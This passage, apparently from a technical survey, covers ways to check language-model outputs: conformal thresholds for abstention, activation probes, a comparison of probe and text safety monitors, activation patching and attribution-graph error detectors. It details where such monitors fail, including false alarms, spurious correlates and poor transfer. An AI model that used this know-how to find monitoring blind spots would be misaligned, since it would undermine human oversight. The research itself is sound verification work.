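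An error rate helps people decide whether to deploy a model. After deployment, the checker can also hold back individual answers. In selective answering, the system answers only if the checker's score passes a threshold, and otherwise refuses or refers the question to a person. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result by its coverage, which is the share of questions answered, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

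The score has to rank right answers above wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Even if a checker's scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, the system must refuse some questions to bring its error rate below the model's. If the model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the user will tolerate a share α of errors among the answers given, the system must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions (Kotte, 2026, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*). For a 24% error rate and a 10% target, that is 15.6%, and a real checker will refuse more because it also rejects some right answers.

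Conformal risk control is a way to set the threshold from labelled examples. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, use it on mathematics problems. Their score comes from the model's own token probabilities: it averages the most surprising tenth of the tokens in the final explanation and answer, so a high score means doubt. The steps are:

1. Collect n labelled problems, let the model answer each once, and score the answers.
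2. Compute j, which is (n + 1)α rounded down.
3. List the scores of the wrong answers from lowest to highest, and take the j-th as the cutoff.
4. In use, submit an answer only if its score is below the cutoff.

With 300 problems and a target of 6.5%, j is 19, so at most 18 of the wrong answers in the labelled set are submitted. A new problem can produce a wrong submission only if its score is among the 19 lowest wrong scores in the combined set of 301. If all orderings of the 301 problems are equally likely, the chance of that is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

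The guarantee is that the probability of submitting a wrong answer is at most α, averaged over random draws of the labelled set and the new problem and over the randomness in the model's answer. Refusals don't count as errors, so the guarantee limits wrong submissions as a share of all problems. The share of wrong answers among those a user sees can be higher than α.

The difference is large in practice. Chen and Li tested Qwen3-8B, after further training, on 300 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem. Without a threshold, the model submitted wrong answers to 30.3% of the problems and right answers to 29.3%. With the threshold, wrong submissions fell to 5.8%, within the 6.5% target, and right ones fell to 16.7%. About a quarter of the submitted answers were still wrong. A single labelled set can also be unrepresentative by chance, so the measured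 rate of wrong submissions can exceed the target. It met the target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, token limit and target.

### Limiting the error rate among accepted answers

Most users would prefer a limit on selective risk, but it is harder to get. The argument above requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes a right one, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. Their method controls selective risk only in the limit of many labels. With a 15% target, it answered 46.2% of conversational questions with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of medical questions with an average error rate of 13.8%.

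The alternative for small samples is a statistical bound that holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled set. As with the rule of three, the developer approves a threshold only if the accepted answers in the labelled set contain so few errors that the result would be unlikely if the true error rate were α. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the standard remedy is to divide δ by the number tested.

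Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates that with 20 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, a 10% target needs at least 51 accepted answers in the labelled set with no errors, and a 5% target needs 104. He then tried the method with three kinds of checker, including a linear probe, on each of seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered grade-school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems per model, and the target was three quarters of each model's ordinary error rate. For 15 of the 21 pairs of model and checker, the test approved a threshold in at most 10% of random draws of the labelled set.

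The best result came from a probe on Qwen3.5-4B, a model that gets about 16% of the problems wrong. A threshold passed the test in 62% of draws. The system answered 39% of the problems on average, counting draws where no threshold passed as zero. With a 5% target, every checker's average coverage was below 0.1%.

Balaji also found that the guarantee is weaker for the thresholds the test approves than δ suggests. δ limits the probability of approving a threshold that breaks the target, but this probability is calculated over all draws, including those in which the test approves nothing and so cannot be wrong. If the test approves a threshold with probability P, up to δ/P of the approved thresholds may break the target. In one simulated setting, the test approved a threshold in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds were too lenient. Most of these overshot only slightly, typically by 4%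 to 12% of the target. Still, a developer who reports such a bound should also report how often the procedure produces one.

A formal proof checker also needs this treatment when a language model translates the problem for it. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a model translate problems and candidate answers into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems, and a manual audit found that about 43% of those proofs matched the original problem. The target was a 15% error rate. None of 20 random splits of the data qualified when the researchers chose among 125 threshold settings and corrected for all of them, but 12 did when they chose one setting on separate data and tested only that one. With a better translator, the first method qualified on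 17 of 20 splits, and 98% of the accepted answers were correct.

A single threshold can also fail to separate different kinds of error. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) set separate limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, one threshold on the model's confidence met both limits but kept only 31% of the correct answers. Adding a second threshold, on a score computed from the model's activations, raised that share to 75%.

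### Labels, distributions and rare events

All of these methods treat the labels as correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined models that turn questions into database queries. Benchmarks usually label a query correct if it returns the expected table from one sample database, but a wrong query can return the right table by luck. The paper used such labels to set thresholds meant to limit wrong answers to 10%. Two human experts put the actual rates for two models at 20.0% and 17.2%. Testing queries on several databases also gave unreliable labels. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers this test rejected to be wrong, along with 15% to 18% of those it accepted.

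The labelled cases must also come from the same distribution as the cases the system handles in use. Only the correction from error rates still works if the share of failures differs between the two. In Kotte's tests, thresholds set on one dataset and applied to another missed their target 14 of 16 times.

A developer can learn little from n labels about events rarer than about 1 in n, even if the labels are perfect and come from the right distribution. In conformal risk control, the limit is exactly 1/(n + 1). If the target α is below that, j is zero and the system refuses every question, so 300 labels cannot support a target below 0.33%. Bounding selective risk at 0.1% requires about 2,300 accepted answers without an error, even with a single threshold.

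Prediction-powered inference can fail less visibly. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the checker misses every failure. A random sample of 500 labelled outputs has a 95% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none and the checker raises no false alarms, every label y and every verdict f is zero. The formula then gives a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, however many unlabelled cases are added. But by the rule of three, the 500 labels are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The usual interval relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few labelled failures.

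Deliberately collecting failures helps to measure a checker's sensitivity, but its specificity is still hard to measure precisely enough. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs and the model fails once in 10,000 outputs, almost every flag is a false alarm. People would have to grade about four million acceptable outputs to measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error of even half the failure rate.

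## What do a model's activations tell a small checker that its answers do not?

A correctness probe uses some of a language model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Probes take almost no compute to run. They usually beat crude signals such as answer length, but they beat a good checker that reads the same text much less often.

### Building a correctness probe

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) follows the usual recipe:

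1. Have the model attempt many tasks. Here there were 444 programming problems.
2. Label each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here an attempt was right if the program passed its tests.
3. For each attempt, record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. Here h had 2,560 entries and came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.
4. Fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is close to the label y. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Fitting minimizes the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights.
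5. Test the probe on tasks that it was not fitted to.

The usual test score is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The code probe reached 0.881, while a checker that used only the prompt's length reached 0.657. AUROC measures only ranking, so estimating an error rate from a probe's scores still requires the labels and corrections described in the previous section.

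The fifth step is essential because a linear classifier with 2,560 weights and an offset can fit any labels on up to 2,561 points, unless the points happen to line up in an unusual way. It could therefore separate 444 programs perfectly even if their labels were random.

Test scores can also be too high. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reports that some of his earlier results were inflated because related examples were in both the training and the test data. Reporting the best test score across all layers and tokens inflates results too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoids this by training a probe for each combination of layer and token, selecting one, and running the final test only once.

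### What a probe costs

The code probe has 2,561 parameters and needs about 5,000 additions and multiplications to score an answer. A second language model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to read a 500-token answer.

Some probes score every token as the model writes. The length of the answer then cancels out, and the second model uses roughly P/H times as much compute as the probe, where P is the number of parameters in the second model and H is the number of activations the probe reads at each token. For P = 4 billion and H = 5,120, this is about 780,000. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) calculated a ratio of about 760,000 for such a pair in *When Do Model Internals Help?*

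These savings depend on reusing the activations from the run that produced the answer. Someone who has only the text must run the model on it again, which takes as much compute as running any other model of that size. Customers of a closed model usually cannot get its activations.

### Choosing among candidate solutions

Checkers that read activations can also help a model answer correctly. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the checker picks one. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, built a checker of this kind with about 2 million parameters. It takes the generator's last-layer activations at the end of each reasoning step, passes them through a two-layer transformer, averages the results and outputs a score s. For every pair of a right solution i and a wrong solution j to the same problem, the training loss is

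log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

which is small when the right solution scores well above the wrong one.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four mathematics benchmarks with four Qwen3 models, using it to choose among eight solutions per problem. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text-only checker with 55 million parameters, in 15 of the 16 settings. A text-reading reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to grade individual steps, did about as well as HSRM on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and better on the harder benchmarks. Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs roughly 100,000 times fewer operations per solution than the 7-billion-parameter model.

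They also varied the checker's input on GSM8K, with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. The AUROC here compares only solutions to the same problem:

| Checker's input | Parameters | Accuracy of chosen solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 2.56 million | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Activations at the last step | 2.12 million | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Activations at every step | 2.12 million | 86.3% | 0.714 |
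| The same, from four layers | 3.69 million | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and activations from four layers | 4.77 million | 86.2% | 0.707 |

This comparison is unfair to text, so it is weaker evidence for activations than it appears. The text checker started from random weights and had to learn to read mathematics from solutions to 500 problems, whereas the activations came from a model that had already learned to read. The text checker's AUROC of 0.519 suggests it learned almost nothing.

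HSRM also did only slightly better than much simpler scores. For each setting, Li and Zhu compared it with whichever of several measures of confidence and length turned out to work best. HSRM did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two, and its median advantage was half a percentage point.

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker with no trained weights. For each solution, it subtracts the activations at the start of the model's reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct solutions and 10,000 incorrect ones. A new solution counts as correct if its difference is closer to the correct average than to the incorrect one, with the distance computed at each layer and averaged across layers. This method still requires as many labels as a trained checker would.

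On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, CLUE classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o judging the final answers. On solutions from a stronger model, Polaris-4B, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%. But 79.2% of those solutions were correct, so labeling them all correct would have been nearly as accurate.

CLUE can also rank solutions. Taking a majority vote among the 16 best-ranked of the smaller model's 64 solutions raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 70.0%, a gain of four problems on a 30-problem test. The method did worse on models trained only to imitate good solutions, barely matching an ordinary majority vote. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which penalizes wrong answers, separates right and wrong reasoning more clearly in the activations.

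### A model that always answers yes

A probe benefits from reading a model's activations because the model has already done some of the work of extracting the information the probe needs. The activations are a fixed function of the weights and the text so far, so anyone with both and enough computing power can recompute them and get the same information.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, lists of premises, each with a conclusion, and asked it whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet a linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.964 on patterns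 of deduction absent from the probe's training data. A simple measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759.

The probe might have been detecting conclusions that sound implausible, so Villuri and colleagues trained other probes with the premises removed or replaced by premises from another problem. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817 without premises and to 0.828 with the replacements. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone, particularly when the change was a negation. In those cases, a probe without the premises still reached 0.933. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, as in "the nurse briefed the surgeon" and "the surgeon briefed the nurse". For these conclusions, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

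Most of this signal was also available without the activations. The model computes a logit for YES and another for NO before it answers. The YES logit minus the NO logit ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. This difference was positive in every case, so the model always said YES. Moving the cutoff from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The probe outperformed the logits by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters.

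The comparison also helps diagnose a model whose answers are uninformative. If the logits rank the cases well, a new cutoff will fix most of the problem. If only the probe ranks them well, the model computes something its output does not express, and white-box access is valuable. If neither does, there may be nothing to find. Villuri and colleagues came close to this last case when they asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The logits scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581.

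The advantage disappeared when the models wrote their own conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Most of the wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a checker could spot without activations.

### Predicting an answer before the model states it

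A probe could be more useful before there is an answer to grade. Kirin tested this on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. In his original test, the probe read the model's reasoning up to the line with the final answer. He later found that on one set of questions, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

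In a stricter test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded attempts that had already stated an answer. On synthetic logic questions, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. Surface features, here the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, reached 0.515.

Kirin then trained text-only checkers on the same tokens. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.552. But DeBERTa-v3-large, an older and smaller language model often used for classifying text, reached 0.770, about the same as the probe. If Kirin had tried only the first two, he might have concluded that the activations contained information that couldn't be learned from the text.

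A probe may also succeed by recognizing hard questions. On 1,164 new questions, token probabilities and simple facts such as the length of the required proof gave an AUROC of 0.681, while the activations alone gave 0.683. Combining them all gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but the word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. Both may have been detecting how soon the answer came, since the wrong answer came sooner in most pairs. When Kirin scored a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, but in only 52% of the others. On grade-school mathematics it did so in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

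Difficulty probably explains much of an earlier result too. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, while the model's uncertainty about its next token and the length of the text together reached at most 0.59. But half of his mathematics problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A checker given only the half each problem came from would score about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than whether a problem was from the easy or hard half.

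### Reading one model's activations to judge another

If a probe mostly detects hard questions, another model's activations should work as well as the model's own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

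A checker gains little from reading a model's own activations instead of another model's, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, matching on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models differed, a model's own activations gave a small advantage on factual questions, typically 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, and none in mathematics. This would make sense if any competent reader can see how hard a problem is, but the facts a model remembers depend on its training.

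A developer without access to a model's internals can predict many of its failures by putting a probe on a different, open model. This still requires labelled answers from the first model.

### How good is the text reader?

Text-only monitors detected harmful replies better than probes did when Guan and colleagues tested both on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, while Qwen3Guard, a safety monitor with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.996. This means the probe put a random harmful reply and a random safe one in the wrong order 1.8% of the time, more than four times as often as the monitor (0.4%). With thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe replies, the probe flagged 19.0% of them and the monitor 5.6%.

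The table compares checkers that read activations with rivals that do not:

| Question | Rival | Rival's AUROC | AUROC with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the program pass its tests? | Prompt length | 0.657 | 0.881 |
| Will the mathematics answer be right? | Token uncertainty and length | at most 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Which grade-school solution is right? | Small text model trained from scratch | 0.519 | 0.714 |
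| Does this conclusion follow? | Word overlap | 0.759 | 0.964 |
| Will the logic answer be right? | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| Did the model write a correct conclusion? | Ten features of the answer | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Is the reply harmful? | Safety monitor with 4 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.982 |

A checker that reads activations does much better than a crude measure or a model with little training. It does only as well as the alternative, or worse, when the alternative is a capable language model or when the failures are obvious in the text. Even the case of the model that always said YES fits this pattern, because the premises and the conclusion are enough to determine whether the conclusion follows, and a 4-billion-parameter model answered 93.2% of those questions correctly.

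*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) is a more promising case for activations. It tries to predict when a safety classifier's verdict will conflict with the policy of the company using it. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe on the classifier's activations caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A text checker based on short word sequences caught between 7% and 56%, and it trailed the probe by at least 21.6 percentage points every time. These conflicts depend partly on the classifier, so the text alone is not enough to predict them. But word sequences are a weak baseline, and a fine-tuned language model might have closed some of the gap.

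Saving compute is often a better reason to use a probe than accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as language-model monitors with around 1 billion parameters, using a tiny fraction of the compute. Combining the two worked better than probes alone. A probe can screen every conversation and pass the doubtful ones to a larger model, which would take too much compute to run on all of them.

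### Is the probe reading the model's work or doing its own?

A high score does not prove that the model has computed whether its answer is right. The probe might have learned to solve the task itself, with the activations serving only as a convenient encoding of the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by training a second probe on random labels. They define a probe's selectivity as

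selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In work on grammar, a control task might give every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that does well on this task is good at memorizing, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

The control is imperfect because it assumes that a probe's accuracy on random labels does not depend on the activations it receives. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

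Other evidence also suggests that the large model, not the simple probe, does most of the computation. In Qwen3-0.6B, a probe for valid conclusions scored at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. Part of this rise is because early activations at one token contain less information about the surrounding text. On the ant problems, when the model had failed to add up the moves, a linear probe could not learn to do so from 1,600 examples. Li and Zhu also found that replacing HSRM's transformer with a simpler network a fifth of the size made little difference.

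It is harder to rule out that a probe has learned a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how probes trained to recognize true statements failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had learned something that only accompanied truth in the training data. Researchers can remove correlates they have thought of, and the code study did this for prompt length by subtracting the part of each activation that it linearly predicts. But this leaves any nonlinear relationship in place, and prompt length is only one sign of a hard problem.

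A more thorough approach is to compare only cases that share the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will help it to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. When compared only on activations from the same position, all 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore did not fully explain the probes' scores, although other correlates could still contribute. Kirin's comparison within questions removed difficulty in the same way, and the remaining difference was largely one of timing.

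A probe that detects only a correlate of error can still be useful. For example, if a model gets hard questions wrong, a probe for difficulty can help decide which answers a person should review. It can't choose between two answers to the same question, though, and it will mislead if the link between difficulty and error changes.

Kirin also tried to improve his model's answers by pushing its activations in directions taken from probes, but every attempt failed. The pushes may have been the wrong size or in the wrong place, or the probes may have found a by-product of the model's reasoning instead of a part of it.

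## Does knowing the mechanism make a checker more reliable?

A probe that detects only a correlate of correctness, such as the difficulty of the question, can fail when the inputs change. A possible remedy is to find which activations produce the model's answer and build the checker on those. These activations should stay informative as long as the model solves the task the same way.

### Testing whether an activation causes the answer

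Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies those activations from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes, the copied activations affect it.

Take a toy network with an input x, two hidden units a = 2x and b = 3x, and an output y = 5a:

| Run | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
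| x = 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| x = 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| x = 1, with a copied from the second run | 8 | 3 | 40 |
| x = 1, with b copied from the second run | 2 | 12 | 10 |

A probe could predict y perfectly from either unit, since both are multiples of x. Patching reveals that only a affects the output.

In a language model, patching can also test what the activations represent. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the first name. In "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to", the answer is "Bob", the second name. Suppose a researcher copies certain activations from the model's run on the second sentence into its run on the first. If those activations hold the position of the answer, the model should now answer "John", the second name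 in the first sentence. If they hold the name itself, it should answer "Bob".

Researchers repeat this on many pairs of inputs and count how often the patched output matches the prediction. The information may occupy only a few directions in the activation vector, so Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a method that learns those directions. If they are the rows of a matrix Q, at right angles and of length one, the patched activation is

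(I − QᵀQ) r₁ + QᵀQ r₂,

where r₁ comes from the run under test and r₂ from the other run. Only the part of r₁ that lies along the learned directions changes.

### Predicting errors when the inputs change

Huang and colleagues then asked whether these causal activations predict a model's mistakes. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks: indirect object identification, judging whether a price is between two bounds (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). They developed their checkers on ordinary prompts and tested them on altered ones. The alterations, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, didn't change the task but made the model less accurate.

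Their most successful checker, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activations that hold the key variable.
3. Copy them into the model's runs on k of the collected prompts.
4. Count how often the patched output is the one that the supposed algorithm predicts. A high share suggests that the new answer is right.

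If the model has computed the variable as it usually does, the copied value should work in the other prompts too. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model is accurate.

The table gives the AUROC for five of the ten alterations, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each test:

| Task and alteration | Best confidence score | Probe at last prompt token | Same probe on causal activations | Counterfactual simulation |
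|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Part of that gain may come from running the model many more times, so comparing the two probe columns is a better test of whether the probe's location matters. Moving the probe to the causal activations raised its AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.22 on six alterations and made almost no difference on the other four, all on MMLU and UnlearnHP. The average gain was about 0.07.

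Causal activations sometimes predict errors less well than other activations. When Huang and colleagues reworded the sentences about indirect objects, the probe on causal activations scored 0.665, while one on activations outside the supposed mechanism scored 0.749. They also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They attribute this to the model computing these activations easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

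The method also takes more work than a probe. Someone must first propose an algorithm and find where the model implements it. Checking an answer of N tokens against k prompts then takes about N × k passes through the model. Huang and colleagues could model little more than the multiple-choice format of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. On unaltered MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the model's own confidence (0.810).

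### Attribution graphs of reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of error without first proposing an algorithm for each task. They replaced each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active at a time. The 32 transcoders have about 34 billion weights in total, more than four times as many as the model.

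Zhao and colleagues drew an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. An edge's weight measures how much one node contributes to another. The algorithm traces these contributions back from the output and discards the weakest, keeping enough of the graph to account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

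A small classifier made of decision trees then predicts whether the step is wrong. Its inputs are summary numbers, not the meanings of the features. They include how many features are active in each layer, how strongly those features fire, how densely the graph is connected, how short the path is from the prompt to the output, and the probability of the model's top token.

The researchers compared this classifier with scores based on the model's logits, measures of how activations change from layer to layer, and two kinds of probe. The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC on each:

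| Checker | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the logits | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Best measure of change across layers | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Graph classifier trained on Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
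| Graph classifier trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The graph classifier beat every other method tested by a wide margin on the task it was trained for, but it would be hard to use as an alarm. When set to catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps are wrong, so about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

The probes in this comparison may be unusually weak. They read the average activation over a step and scored barely above guessing. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, they did best when reading the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. The comparison also leaves out a language model that reads the reasoning, although Zhao and colleagues used one, Llama 3.3 70B, to help label the steps.

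It is also unclear how much the classifier learns from the mechanism. On arithmetic, removing the numbers that describe the graph's shape lowered the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those that describe the activity and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.883. When Zhao and colleagues drew the graph just before each step instead of just after it, the score on GSM8K was 0.703, no worse than with the later graph. So on that task, the classifier may be recognizing steps that are likely to go wrong, such as difficult ones, rather than a trace of the mistake itself.

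The graph classifier transferred poorly between tasks. In six tests on a task absent from its training data, it beat the best untrained score only once, when it was trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions. Two results were worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this, but it requires labelled errors from every task in advance. Huang and colleagues dealt with an easier form of transfer, in which the inputs changed but the task stayed the same.

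Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9, then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, it gave the correct answer, −41.

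These corrections are evidence that the features influence which operation the model performs. They are weaker evidence that the classifier had found the cause of the errors, because the researchers already knew which operation was wrong and chose the feature accordingly. Two successes are also too few to estimate how often such a correction would work. Zhao and colleagues say their method requires too much computation for a practical verifier and present it as a research tool.

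He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied the same approach to lines of code written by a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. The best competing method in each language scored between 0.514 and 0.591, but none of the competing methods was a trained probe. A classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62, so the signs of error again depended heavily on the training data.

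### Readable features against plain probes

Features from a sparse autoencoder might also make a checker more robust. If each feature corresponds to a single concept, a probe that uses only a few should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them.

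They then simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The ordinary options included linear probes and small neural networks that read the raw activations. When autoencoder probes were added, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The autoencoder probes gave no benefit on average with few training examples or unbalanced classes, and they did not beat plain linear probes when some labels were wrong.

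They also generalized worse than plain linear probes on eight datasets with altered inputs. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English examples but did not indicate that the feature would miss the French ones.

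An earlier positive result may have depended on a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes combining information from every token beat plain probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could combine tokens too. In one grammar dataset with many wrong labels, however, a single autoencoder feature classified the mislabelled sentences better than a plain probe did, though the two were about equally accurate overall.

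Follow-up work in 2026 mostly supports this. *Shaped SAEs* tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets and found only marginal improvements over other autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* used artificial activations with known features, so the labels were certain. Plain probes averaged 0.974 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders with important parts left at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at detecting concepts and at changing a model's predictions. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's real concepts.

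Plain probes also have problems with unfamiliar inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both kinds of probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the study recovered the concepts by solving for the active features separately for each input instead of using a trained encoder.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

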